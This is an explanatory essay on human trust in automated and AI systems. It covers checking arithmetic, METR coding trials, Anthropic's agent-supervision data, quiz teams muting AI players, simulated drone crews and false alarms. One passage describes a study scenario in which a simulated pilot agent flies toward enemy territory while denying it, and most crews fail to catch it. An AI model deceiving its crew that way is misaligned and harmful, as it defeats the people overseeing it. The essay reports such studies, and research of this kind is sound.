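Suppose that checking a machine's output takes 100 seconds and doing the task by hand takes 120. If an error wastes ten minutes, a check is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 21 per cent. If an error wastes an hour, the threshold drops to 2.9 per cent. People should therefore check a machine that is wrong one time in ten in the second case but not in the first. This is one reason it makes little sense to ask how much people should check "the AI" in general.

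Her third option is to skip the check and do the item by hand, which takes 120 seconds. A check takes 100 seconds, plus another 120 if it reveals an error, so working by hand is quicker on average when the chance of error is above one in six. When a check takes nearly as long as the work itself, it is therefore useful only over a narrow range of trust. Below that range, it makes sense to set the machine's answer aside, much as Muir and Moray's operators did.

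Trust matters here because nobody knows *p*, the machine's true chance of error. A person acts on her own estimate of it, and she can lose time if that estimate is too high or too low. Suppose that *p* is 10 per cent and each error wastes ten minutes. Someone who believes the machine is wrong 30 per cent of the time will do each item by hand, spending 120 seconds to avoid an expected loss of only 60 seconds. If each error instead wastes an hour, someone who believes the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time will accept everything. She saves an average of 112 seconds of checking and fixing per item, but loses an average of 360 seconds to errors.

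Under this rule, if all the items look alike, they have the same *p*, so she should check all of them or none. Checking a random quarter makes sense only as a way to learn about the machine's error rate, and she will learn slowly. If the machine is wrong one time in ten, a random sample of 25 suggestions will contain no errors about 7 per cent of the time.

Checks and manual work can both go wrong, although this arithmetic assumes they are always right. In the spacecraft experiment, 77 students rejected the final wrong diagnosis and five accepted it after looking at everything, so a complete check failed at least 6 per cent of the time. The instrument used for the check can also be wrong. The pump's display was faulty in six of the nine pasteurisation conditions, and nine of Jieun Lee's twelve operators noticed that something was wrong but could not say how faults in the pump differed from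 faults in the display. Taking over from automation demands manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault (Bainbridge, 1983), and people who rarely do the work tend to lose both.

If a check catches only a share *d* of errors, the rule becomes to check when *p*·*d*·(*L* − *h*) > *c*. A check that catches half of them doubles the threshold, from 2.9 to 5.7 per cent in the one-hour case. If manual work is sometimes wrong too, the zeros in the table are too low, and switching the machine off is less attractive than the table suggests.

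### When distrust becomes manual work

Soldiers in a US Army experiment behaved much like the operators of the pasteurisation plant. In 2020, crews at Fort Carson in Colorado took part in live-fire gunnery and training exercises with a crewed vehicle and an uncrewed armed one. Brewer, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that the crews often achieved qualifying scores on the gunnery standards, but their trust was low to moderate. They chose to do many tasks manually and were slow to use the technology, even after substantial training.

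Brewer and colleagues suggest that the technology was at an early stage and completely new to its users. The soldiers' choice looks reasonable under the checking rule, because they had little basis for estimating how often the machine would be wrong, an error with a live weapon can do serious harm, and they already knew how to do the work by hand. The exercises do not show that low trust caused the manual work. Doing the work by hand could instead have kept trust low, since people who seldom use a system have few chances to see it succeed. The scores also do not show what the crews gave up by doing the work themselves, because there was no comparison crew that trusted the vehicles more.

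A randomised trial of AI coding tools comes closer to testing whether a machine's help is worth its overhead. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI than without (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Reading, checking and correcting the tools' output may have taken more time than the tools saved, as happens in the model when someone checks everything. But the figure covers whole tasks, so on its own it doesn't show how much of the extra time went on checking.

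The developers in the trial also overestimated AI's effect on their time, by 40 percentage points on average, according to a later METR report on a survey of technical workers, discussed below. Someone who wrongly believes that a tool saves her time has no reason to change how much she relies on it or how carefully she checks its work.

This result is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than later ones. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because trust in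 AI had begun to affect which developers took part and which tasks were included.

Many developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. The experiment was therefore missing many of the people who relied on AI most and many of the tasks they relied on it for. Some developers' hours were also hard to count because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

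Asking people avoids that problem but again relies on their own estimates, which can be wrong. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR warns that the answers may be too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. About 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, so the sample probably leans towards people with strong views about AI.

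### From approving to interrupting

Trust can change what kind of checking people do, as well as how much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default, users have to approve each action before the agent takes it. They can also switch on full auto-approval, which lets the agent proceed without asking, and they can interrupt it at any time.

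People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.) This suggests that experience didn't simply make people less careful, since interruptions should then have fallen or stayed level. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve actions one at a time, whereas experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when something goes wrong.

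In the model, approving every action means spending effort to check every item, and a user who approves by reflex still spends effort without really checking. Watching the agent takes less effort per action and lets her focus where she suspects trouble, but it only works if she can recognise trouble in time and undo what the agent has done. Software suits watching well because people can test and compare it before release. Anthropic warns that the shift from approving to watching may be slower or look different in fields where verifying the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

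These trends may have other explanations. The analysis covers accounts opened since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users were unusually committed, and some may have preferred auto-approval from the start. People who disliked the agent's work presumably stopped using it and dropped out of the later figures. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. Since manual approval is the default, part of the rise in auto-approval may just reflect the time people took to change the setting. Both trends are averages over all users, so they don't show whether the people who switched on auto-approval were the same people who interrupted more.

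Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct something. In 17 per cent, they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent because they already had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32 per cent share holds for experienced users, they corrected the agent or gave it more information in about 3 per cent of turns.

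Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This does not contradict the rise among customers, because the employee figure is per session and the customer figure is per turn, and the product was improving during those months. It does mean that users in general cannot be assumed to interrupt more as they gain experience.

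On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35 per cent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In 11 per cent, it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Such questions help a user who has stopped inspecting every step, provided that the agent asks when it is likely to be wrong. Anthropic concedes that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

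In traffic from other companies' software built on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Harder tasks presumably contain more errors, which ought to justify more checks, but they also have more steps, and approving each one soon becomes impractical.

### Turning the machine off

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes quiz tournaments in which people had to decide whether to let a machine act without being able to check it first. Nine teams, made up of 23 experienced players, competed alongside 16 AI agents that they knew only by nicknames. On the opening questions, any human or AI player could buzz in. A right answer earned ten points. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of that question, and it cost five points if it came before the question ended. Teams could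 mute an AI teammate between questions, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

In one quiz game, an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90 per cent confidence when the moderator had only mentioned a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team muted it at once.

Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than Gor and colleagues estimate they would have with the AIs left on, and these eight achieved 79 per cent of the best possible gain. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily. Muting helped even though the AIs' buzzes earned points on average. A right answer gained ten points and a wrong one lost five, so an AI would lose points on average only if it was wrong more than two times in three, and the AIs' buzzes were wrong 29.4 per cent of the time. But a buzz also took the question away from human teammates,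 who were wrong only 20.0 per cent of the time, so a team that trusted the AI often gave up a better answer of its own.

The best predictor of muting was the AI's recent accuracy. Gor and colleagues compared each muting decision with that of an imaginary team that knew in advance how every AI would behave. Only 9 per cent of decisions came at the ideal moment, while 73 per cent came later and 18 per cent came earlier. The early decisions came an average of 9.8 questions too soon in a game of 20. Even sensible players would usually mute late, because a team learns that an AI is unreliable by watching it get questions wrong, though Gor and colleagues treat late muting as overtrust. The early decisions are better evidence of misjudgement, as a few bad answers seem to have led teams to give up on AIs that would have helped them.

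A team that distrusted an AI's judgement of when to buzz could mute it and still use its knowledge, which is a finer choice than most products offer. The team that answered an opening question correctly went on to a three-part bonus, in which the players agreed on an answer and then saw suggestions from both their AI teammates, muted or not, with confidence scores and explanations. The players' answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time before they saw the suggestions, and their final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time.

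In about half of the cases, the players had no answer of their own or were unsure of it, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3 per cent of the time. Because they knew too little to check the answer themselves, they used the easier test of whether the two AIs agreed. Agreement between the AIs was the reason for 54.8 per cent of the revisions that teams made with AI help, and all of those revisions were right. Confidence scores guided only 2.2 per cent, and following them was right 52.3 per cent of the time.

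Comparing two AIs' answers takes almost no effort, but it is a weak check if the AIs tend to make the same mistakes. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up their own correct answer more than 10 per cent of the time, against 1.7 per cent overall. An AI's agreement with the team was more harmful. When one AI repeated the team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available correct one 64.5 per cent of the time.

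## Volunteering information and asking for it: experiments with simulated drone crews

Unlike the quiz players, who could mute an AI and carry on without it, crew members who each hold part of the information have to keep exchanging messages, even with a partner they may have stopped trusting. Nancy Cooke and her colleagues, now at Arizona State University, have studied such crews since 1997, using a simulated drone. They recorded the crews' messages and asked members how much they trusted each other, so their experiments can test whether trust and communication change together.

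### The simulated drone

The task imitates the ground station of the US Air Force's Predator drone, and the crew has to photograph targets. A navigator plans the route and knows the limits on speed, altitude and distance at each point along it. A pilot flies the aircraft but doesn't know those limits. A photographer works the camera, whose settings suit only certain altitudes and speeds. All three communicate by text chat. For each target, the navigator sends the pilot the limits, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture came out. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and has 11 to 20 targets.

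In most of the experiments below, a trained experimenter in another room played the pilot, following a script with a limited vocabulary. The navigator and photographer were recruits who believed that the pilot was an artificial agent. This setup, called a Wizard of Oz study, let researchers make the "agent" fail in the same way for every crew. The recruits had a sheet of sample messages to copy, because the pilot supposedly understood only simple phrasing.

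In one experiment, 22 crews each flew ten missions over two seven-hour sessions, held a week or two apart. Every mission after the first included a display failure and an agent failure. In a display failure, a crew member's screen lost information, so the pilot, for example, might have to get the altitude and airspeed from the photographer. In an agent failure, the pilot asked the same question over and over, flew on before the photographer had taken the picture, or adjusted the altitude for the wrong target. The crew had about 400 seconds to overcome the failure and get a good photograph. The last mission ended with a simulated cyber-attack, in which the pilot headed for enemy territory while denying it. McNeese, Demir and colleagues report in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that crews overcame 65 per cent of the display failures and 64 per cent of the agent failures,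 but only 41 per cent of the crews dealt with the attack.

### What a question costs

Communication overhead is the time, effort and attention that communication takes from the task. MacMillan and colleagues (2004) used it to explain why human teams that talk less can sometimes do better. Waiting for messages to be read is part of the overhead. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, compared ten all-human crews that spoke over an intercom with ten that typed. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message, and performance was better where the wait was shorter.

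At that rate, a question and its answer involve about 21 seconds of waiting, not counting typing. A teammate who sends the fact unasked halves the wait, but only if the other person needs it. If a share *a* of unrequested messages turn out to be needed, delivering one useful fact takes 1/*a* messages on average. Asking for it takes two, so volunteering information uses fewer messages when *a* is above one half. This count leaves out the attention wasted on useless messages. It also assumes that whoever lacks a fact knows to ask for it, which often isn't true.

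The anticipation ratio is the number of pushes (messages volunteering information) divided by the number of pulls (messages asking for it). A crew that pushes 60 messages and pulls 40 has a ratio of 1.5, which rises to 3.5 if it later pushes 70 and pulls 20. Entin and Serfaty (1999) found that good teams rely on implicit coordination, in which members predict what the others need and send it without being asked. On this view, a rising ratio is a sign that a team has built a shared understanding of who does what, and this helps most when the work gets hard and nobody has time for questions.

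Crews seem to volunteer more information and ask for less with practice. In another of Cooke and colleagues' experiments, 20 crews sent more updates on their own status as the missions went on. Questions about other people's status fell from 12.5 in the first mission to 8.3 in the fifth, although that drop could be due to chance.

### When the pilot failed

The researchers used the 22 crews to test whether the same pattern held when a crew's machine partner broke down. They sorted the crews into eight high, seven medium and seven low performers, based on mission score, efficiency at each target and number of failures overcome. Two experimenters then coded the chat messages, counting status updates, suggestions and plans as pushes, and enquiries and repeated requests as pulls. Each cell below gives the average pushes per minute, the average pulls per minute and, in brackets, the anticipation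 ratio calculated from those two averages.

| Crews | No failure | Display failure | Agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performing | 1.18, 0.81 (1.46) | 1.59, 1.22 (1.30) | 2.04, 1.63 (1.25) |
| Medium-performing | 1.12, 0.68 (1.65) | 1.43, 1.04 (1.38) | 1.57, 1.26 (1.25) |
| Low-performing | 0.94, 0.85 (1.11) | 1.42, 1.35 (1.05) | 1.50, 1.39 (1.08) |

When the agent acting as pilot failed, high-performing crews sent 2.04 messages a minute volunteering information, and low-performing crews sent 1.50. High performers volunteered information considerably more often after a pilot failure, which was harder to diagnose, than after a screen failure, while low performers did so at about the same rate after either.

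The researchers had expected the better crews to ask fewer questions and push more information as failures got harder. Instead, the high performers also pulled the most during agent failures, though their lead was statistically significant only over the medium performers. Their anticipation ratio therefore fell as the trouble got worse. The medium performers had the highest ratio when nothing was wrong, and the same ratio as the high performers when the pilot failed. The ratio sets the low performers apart but does not distinguish the high performers from the medium ones, because it does not measure how much information the crews exchanged. The total number of chat messages does no better, as it did not differ significantly between the three groups.

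In routine work, asking fewer questions is a sign of a well-practised crew, because a question often means that somebody failed to anticipate a need. But when the pilot starts behaving strangely, nobody can predict what the others need to know. In the terms used above, *a* falls, and asking may become the more efficient way to get a fact. A crew that still asked few questions would save a little time but stay confused. However, pushing replaced pulling in the fourth and eighth missions, when the most severe display failure and the most severe agent failure came together, perhaps because the crews had no time to wait for answers. Over all the missions, pushing rose and pulling fell slightly.

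Three features of the experiment weaken the evidence linking messages to performance. The researchers ranked the crews partly by how many failures they overcame, and a crew could overcome a failure only by sending or requesting the right information, so some connection was built in. The message rates were also calculated per minute of failure. A crew that solved a problem quickly sent its messages in less time, so a high rate may partly be a result of doing well. The coding also covered the pilot's messages, and a pilot stuck on one question adds to the pulls even if the humans request nothing more. That may be part of why pulling rose in every group when the agent failed, though it doesn't explain why high performers pushed more.

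### How far the crews trusted the pilot

The navigators and photographers answered 25 questions on trust after the fourth and tenth missions. McNeese and colleagues report that trust in the agent fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale, and that the fall did not differ significantly between high, medium and low performers. The overall change between sessions was of borderline significance (p = 0.051). They describe the scale in opposite directions in different places, but their conclusions hold only if 5 means strong agreement.

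They also conclude that low-performing crews trusted the agent less. The evidence is weak because it comes from only one of the 25 questions, on whether the person would tell the pilot about her own mistakes. Low performers averaged 3.31, medium performers 4.35 and high performers 3.79, and only the gap between low and medium was significant. *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), a later journal article, repeats the conclusion.

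The same questionnaire gives stronger evidence about trust between the two humans. Members of low-performing crews were more inclined to want a way to monitor each other (4.00, against 2.50 in high-performing crews) and less willing to admit mistakes to each other. Low trust could plausibly have harmed performance, because a crew member who hides a mistake withholds information that the others may need. Poor performance could equally have made people wary of each other, and McNeese and colleagues leave open which caused which.

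Crew members generally trusted each other more than they trusted the pilot. On average, they rated their comfort with handing over a critical task they could not monitor at 2.67 for the pilot and 3.63 for the other human. This fits the earlier finding that people watch a machine more when they trust it less, although crew members here only reported what they wanted to do.

The fall in trust may have been justified, since the pilot failed in every mission from the second onwards. The high-performing crews came to see it as more machine-like and less enjoyable to work with. There was no comparison group whose pilot worked properly, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to the failures and how much to long days at a console.

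Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, examined whether trust helped the same 22 crews recover from failures. Crews overcame the most agent failures when their trust in the pilot was moderate, and fewer when it was very high or very low. One plausible reason is that someone had to notice that the pilot was wrong, which is harder for a person who trusts it completely, and then keep sending it the correct information, which seems pointless to a person who has given up on it. Trust did not significantly predict recovery from display failures, which makes sense because the pilot had not caused them.

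However, the relationship is weak, with trust explaining 12 per cent of the variation in recovery. The analysis also treated more than 80 questionnaires from 22 crews as independent. Two people who work with the same pilot for 14 hours are likely to give related answers, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

Demir and colleagues also tested whether the timing of a crew's messages was related to its trust. For each minute, they recorded which of the three members had sent a message. They then compared every pair of minutes and counted a match if each member had done the same in both. The recurrence rate is the share of pairs that match. If all three members wrote in minutes one and three, only the navigator wrote in minute two, and nobody wrote in minute four, one of the six pairs matches and the rate is 17 per cent. They interpret a high rate as a sign that a crew is closely coupled.

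Crews that exchanged messages in a more regular pattern trusted the pilot more but recovered from fewer of its failures. Regular messages may reassure people while the pilot is making mistakes, and correcting them may require breaking the pattern. The measure records only who wrote and when, so it cannot show whether the messages were useful.

### From "please" to "it"

People also changed how they addressed the pilot. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cohen, Demir and colleagues had two experimenters note when the 22 crews treated the pilot as a person, by writing "please" or "sorry", calling it "he" or "she", or asking how it felt, and when they called it "it" or "synthetic agent". The sample messages contained none of this language, so people had added it themselves.

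Humanlike language was less common in the eighth and ninth missions than in the second, and object-like language increased over the experiment. Both kinds of language jumped in the final mission, when the cyber-attack struck. Over the same period, the photographers' trust in the pilot fell, while the navigators' trust started lower and showed no clear change. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the photographers had more chances to revise their opinion of the pilot because they had to negotiate with it. The researchers also think that a machine might one day track trust through such language, without a questionnaire, and offer an explanation or apology when trust drops.

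The evidence does not yet support that use. Tests across all ten missions found no significant change in either kind of language, and the differences above come from exploratory comparisons between particular missions. The two experimenters agreed only moderately on what counted as humanlike. People may also drop "please" simply because they have typed it many times.

### Does volunteering information build trust?

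A person has a reason to trust a teammate who keeps sending her what she needs. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues looked for this effect in a different group of 30 crews, each of which spent one seven-hour day on five missions. The first mission was routine, and the other four included failures. Bhatti and colleagues counted only pushes that anticipated a need, and measured trust after the first and last missions.

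Once failures began, the humans pushed more information to each other and to the pilot, though the increase from photographer to pilot was not quite significant. Trust between the humans tended to rise, while trust in the pilot fell. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that pushing is associated with trust between people but not with trust in the agent. They could not tell whether people push more to teammates they already trust or come to trust teammates who push. The routine mission always came first, so shared experience may also have raised both pushing and trust between the humans. The results are not fully consistent, since one passage reports that navigators trusted photographers less in the missions with failures.

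Average pushing and average trust can rise together without the crews that pushed most also trusting most. Bhatti's master's thesis, *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust* (2021), tested whether the two were linked in 28 of the crews. In the missions with failures, the correlation between pushing and trust was 0.06 for pushes from navigator to photographer and 0.17 for pushes from photographer to navigator. In the routine mission, it was −0.02 for pushes from navigator to photographer. None of these correlations was significant. A more complex analysis of the missions with failures linked photographers' trust to a moderate amount of pushing from navigators, but the whole model explained only 11 per cent of the variation in trust. These results are at best weak support for using pushes as a measure of trust.

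The finding about the agent is also easy to misread because the scripted pilot answered questions about its own role but never volunteered information. The experiment could therefore test whether people volunteer more information to an agent they trust, but not whether they come to trust an agent that volunteers information to them. The second question is more useful to a designer.

### How one member's habits spread

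A pilot that never volunteers information may lead its teammates to stop volunteering it too. This is an example of entrainment, in which one member's way of sharing information spreads to the rest of the team. Bhatti cites a 2017 study by Demir, McNeese and Cooke in which the human teammates stopped volunteering information when the synthetic one stopped.

Some of the evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which the artificial pilot was an actual computer program. The US Air Force Research Laboratory had built it on ACT-R, a computer model of how people remember, decide and act. Cooke and colleagues compared ten crews that flew with this program, ten that had an inexperienced human pilot and ten whose pilot was an experimenter skilled at exchanging information. The skilled pilot sent facts and asked for them at set points, so that each fact reached the right person in time for the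 target.

| Pilot | Average crew score | Change over the missions |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial agent | 293 | Fell |
| Inexperienced human | 249 | No significant change |
| Skilled experimenter | 398 | Rose |

Crews with the artificial pilot did about as well as those with a novice, since the difference between 293 and 249 could be chance. But they asked for information more than they volunteered it. The program evidently had trouble with teamwork. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it had scored 889 as a pilot, against an average of 767 for human pilots, but in crews with real people its pilot score was the lowest of the three kinds of crew. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, also compared three kinds of team and found that teams with an artificial member performed as well as all-human teams but communicated and coordinated less well.

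Entrainment would explain the results at both ends of the table. When a limited agent asks for each fact, its partners get used to waiting for the question, and nobody learns to think ahead. When a skilled pilot sends facts early and asks for what is missing, the others learn the routine. The researchers based one of the three kinds of training for the later 30 crews on this idea.

The scores alone do not prove that communication habits spread through the crew. An experienced pilot also flies better, which raises the crew's score even if nobody else communicates differently. A limited agent's partners could volunteer less information without picking up its habits, because people have little reason to offer facts to a program that may not understand them. The agent also stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers had to estimate those scores. The best test would be whether navigators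 and photographers changed how they wrote to each other, since neither explanation predicts that they would.

### Two groups of crews, one hidden human

These results are less independent than they look. The push and pull rates, the fall in trust, the benefit of moderate trust and the shift from "please" to "it" all come from the same 22 crews, and both of Bhatti's analyses use the same 30 crews. If the 22 crews were unusual, every result from them would be off in a related way, and agreement between the papers would not rule this out. The earlier experiments used other crews, but the same research group ran them with a version of the same task.

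The participants were mostly students and other young people from around the university, about 23 years old on average. They had roughly an hour of training and knew that nobody would be hurt if the drone missed a target. Professional crews have more practice at anticipating each other and face higher stakes. The questionnaires are another weakness. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) points out that existing trust surveys, developed for people or for automation, may miss what is particular to mixed teams.

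The Wizard of Oz method also depends on the recruits believing the story. In one of Cooke and colleagues' earlier experiments, half of the crews were told that their pilot was synthetic when it was really another participant. Asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected a human, 90 per cent of the navigators and photographers on those crews said yes. That figure probably overstates the problem for the 22 and 30 crews in the later experiments, because Cooke and colleagues think the question was leading, and because the earlier pilot was an ordinary participant who did not follow the restricted script used later. But a person who suspects that the "agent" is an experimenter may well forgive its mistakes, or test it, in ways she would not with a machine.

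The pilot's poor language skills are the most dated part of these experiments. In the 30-crew study, the pilot ignored misspelled or unclear messages, and the humans worked from sample phrases. Agents built on language models can handle typing errors and loose phrasing, so they should rarely need to repeat a question because they could not parse the answer. Some of the overhead in the drone task came from wording messages so the pilot could understand them, and most of that should disappear. The scripted pilot also made it impossible to test whether a machine that anticipates people's needs earns their trust and leads them to volunteer more information. Researchers can now run that test, because newer agents can volunteer information themselves.

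Better language does not remove the other failures. An agent can write perfect English and still fly on before the photographer is ready, because that mistake comes from misjudging what a teammate needs. Fluency might make some failures harder to catch. Most crews did not stop the hijacked pilot that denied where it was going, even though it had only a small vocabulary. A fluent agent can also produce status updates with almost no effort, but each one still takes a person just as much attention to read. The share of pushes that people need therefore matters more than it did when a pilot had to type them.

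## Alarms, approval requests and lost attention

An alarm is a message that a machine sends without being asked. As with the drone crews, such messages save effort only if people need a good share of them. When the danger is rare, people may need very few, even from an excellent alarm.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose a sensor in the pasteurisation plant takes 100,000 readings, and 100 of them come from a real fault. The alarm sounds for 99 per cent of those 100 readings and for 5 per cent of the normal ones. The operator hears 99 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is real.

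Call the share of readings that come from a fault *b* (the base rate), the share of faults that set off the alarm *h*, and the share of normal readings that set it off *f*. Then

share of alarms that are real = *b*·*h* / (*b*·*h* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

The table keeps *h* at 99 per cent and varies the other two.

| Readings from a fault | Normal readings that set off the alarm | Real alarms per 100,000 readings | False alarms per 100,000 readings | Share of alarms that are real |
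|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 49,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Catching more faults barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the alarm caught all 100 faults instead of 99, about 2 per cent of alarms would still be real. Half would be real only if false alarms were about as rare as faults. Designers often choose a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms, because it misses fewer faults and a missed fault usually does more harm than an unnecessary check.

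The top row resembles most experiments. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people respond to imperfect warning systems, Schuler (2024) notes that real hazards are rare and that researchers make them more common in the laboratory. Participants may therefore have had much better reason to believe an alarm than operators do at work.

An operator can trust the same alarm almost completely when it is silent. In the one-in-1,000 case with 5 per cent false alarms, only one of the 94,906 readings without an alarm comes from a fault. An operator who trusts the alarm equally whether it sounds or stays silent will be badly wrong in one of those situations. Checking an alarm that has a 2 per cent chance of indicating a fault is still worthwhile if the benefit of catching a fault is more than about 50 times the burden of a check.

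### Crying wolf

People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly to later alarms, or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant, where the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. When people had no way to check an alarm and few alarms were real, many ignored them. Once they could check, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. But when the researchers made people's other task more demanding, they went back to ignoring alarms. The effect seems to come from a shortage of attention as well as a loss of trust.

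Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. For every rise of ten percentage points in the share of alarms that were real, the rate at which people acted on alarms without checking them rose by about seven points, and the rate at which they checked them fell by about five. The five-point figure comes from only three articles.

Joachim Meyer argued in the early 2000s that people's compliance with alarms should depend on how many alarms are real, and that their reliance on silence should depend on how many silences are safe. On this view, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

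Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for faults, which occurred in half of the 80 test trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60 per cent of the time. One of these two aids erred only by raising false alarms and the other only by missing faults, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

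| Aid | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed faults | Tracking error while the aid was silent | Seconds to report a fault when an alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 131 | 0.91 (no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 243 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 182 | 0.37 |

(The report's text gives the top two tracking figures the other way round, but that order would contradict its conclusion that the perfect aid helped.)

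Misses had the effects that Meyer's account predicts. Students whose aid missed faults reacted to its alarms as fast as those with a perfect aid, because its alarms were always real. They did not rely on its silence, and accepted it in only 5 per cent of the cases where the aid missed a fault. Watching the gauge made them less accurate on the joystick.

False alarms reduced both behaviours. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to report a real fault as those with a perfect aid, presumably because they looked at the gauge first. They also tracked the target much less accurately while the aid was silent, although it never missed a fault and they did not need to check the gauge. An earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes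 to the gauges in simulated drone flights.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they damage a person's opinion of the whole machine. That fits the earlier finding that people supervising three displays overlooked misses far more often than false alarms. The students may also have been preparing for the next alarm. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so anyone who meant to verify its alarms had reason to look at the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because looking ahead should have made the students answer faster, but they answered more slowly. The experiment had only eight people in each group, so it cannot rule this explanation out.

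A later experiment made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images. A red cue before an image meant the digit was probably there, a green cue meant it probably was not, and students learned after each image whether they had been right. Varying the share of correct green cues between 75 and 95 per cent did not change how students responded to red cues. But when only 75 per cent of red cues were correct, students made no use of the green ones, even though 90 per cent of those were correct. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear missing something more than they fear a false alarm, so any loss of trust in the machine makes them less willing to relax.

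The evidence therefore supports the view that misses weaken only reliance, while false alarms weaken both reliance and compliance. This does not mean that designers should always prefer misses. Schuler cites work by Gérard and Manzey in which people were far more sensitive to misses. The share of alarms that were real had to fall from 90 to 70 per cent to cut blind compliance by about a quarter, but blind reliance fell by as much when the share of silences that were safe fell from 98 to 93 per cent. In an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots did better with an aid that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of both.

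### Drug allergy alerts

Hospital drug allergy alerts show how far people's response to alarms can fall. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied the allergy alerts prescribers received at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023. Each alert halts an order until the prescriber accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason. Prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of the 101,492 alerts, which came at a rate of about 278 a day.

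Many of these overrides were probably right. Only 9.7 per cent of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. Nearly a third of the recorded reactions were nausea or vomiting, which are not immune reactions. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52 per cent had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues infer that the software could suppress between half and 70 per cent of the alerts, though they did not confirm that the patients had tolerated the drugs.

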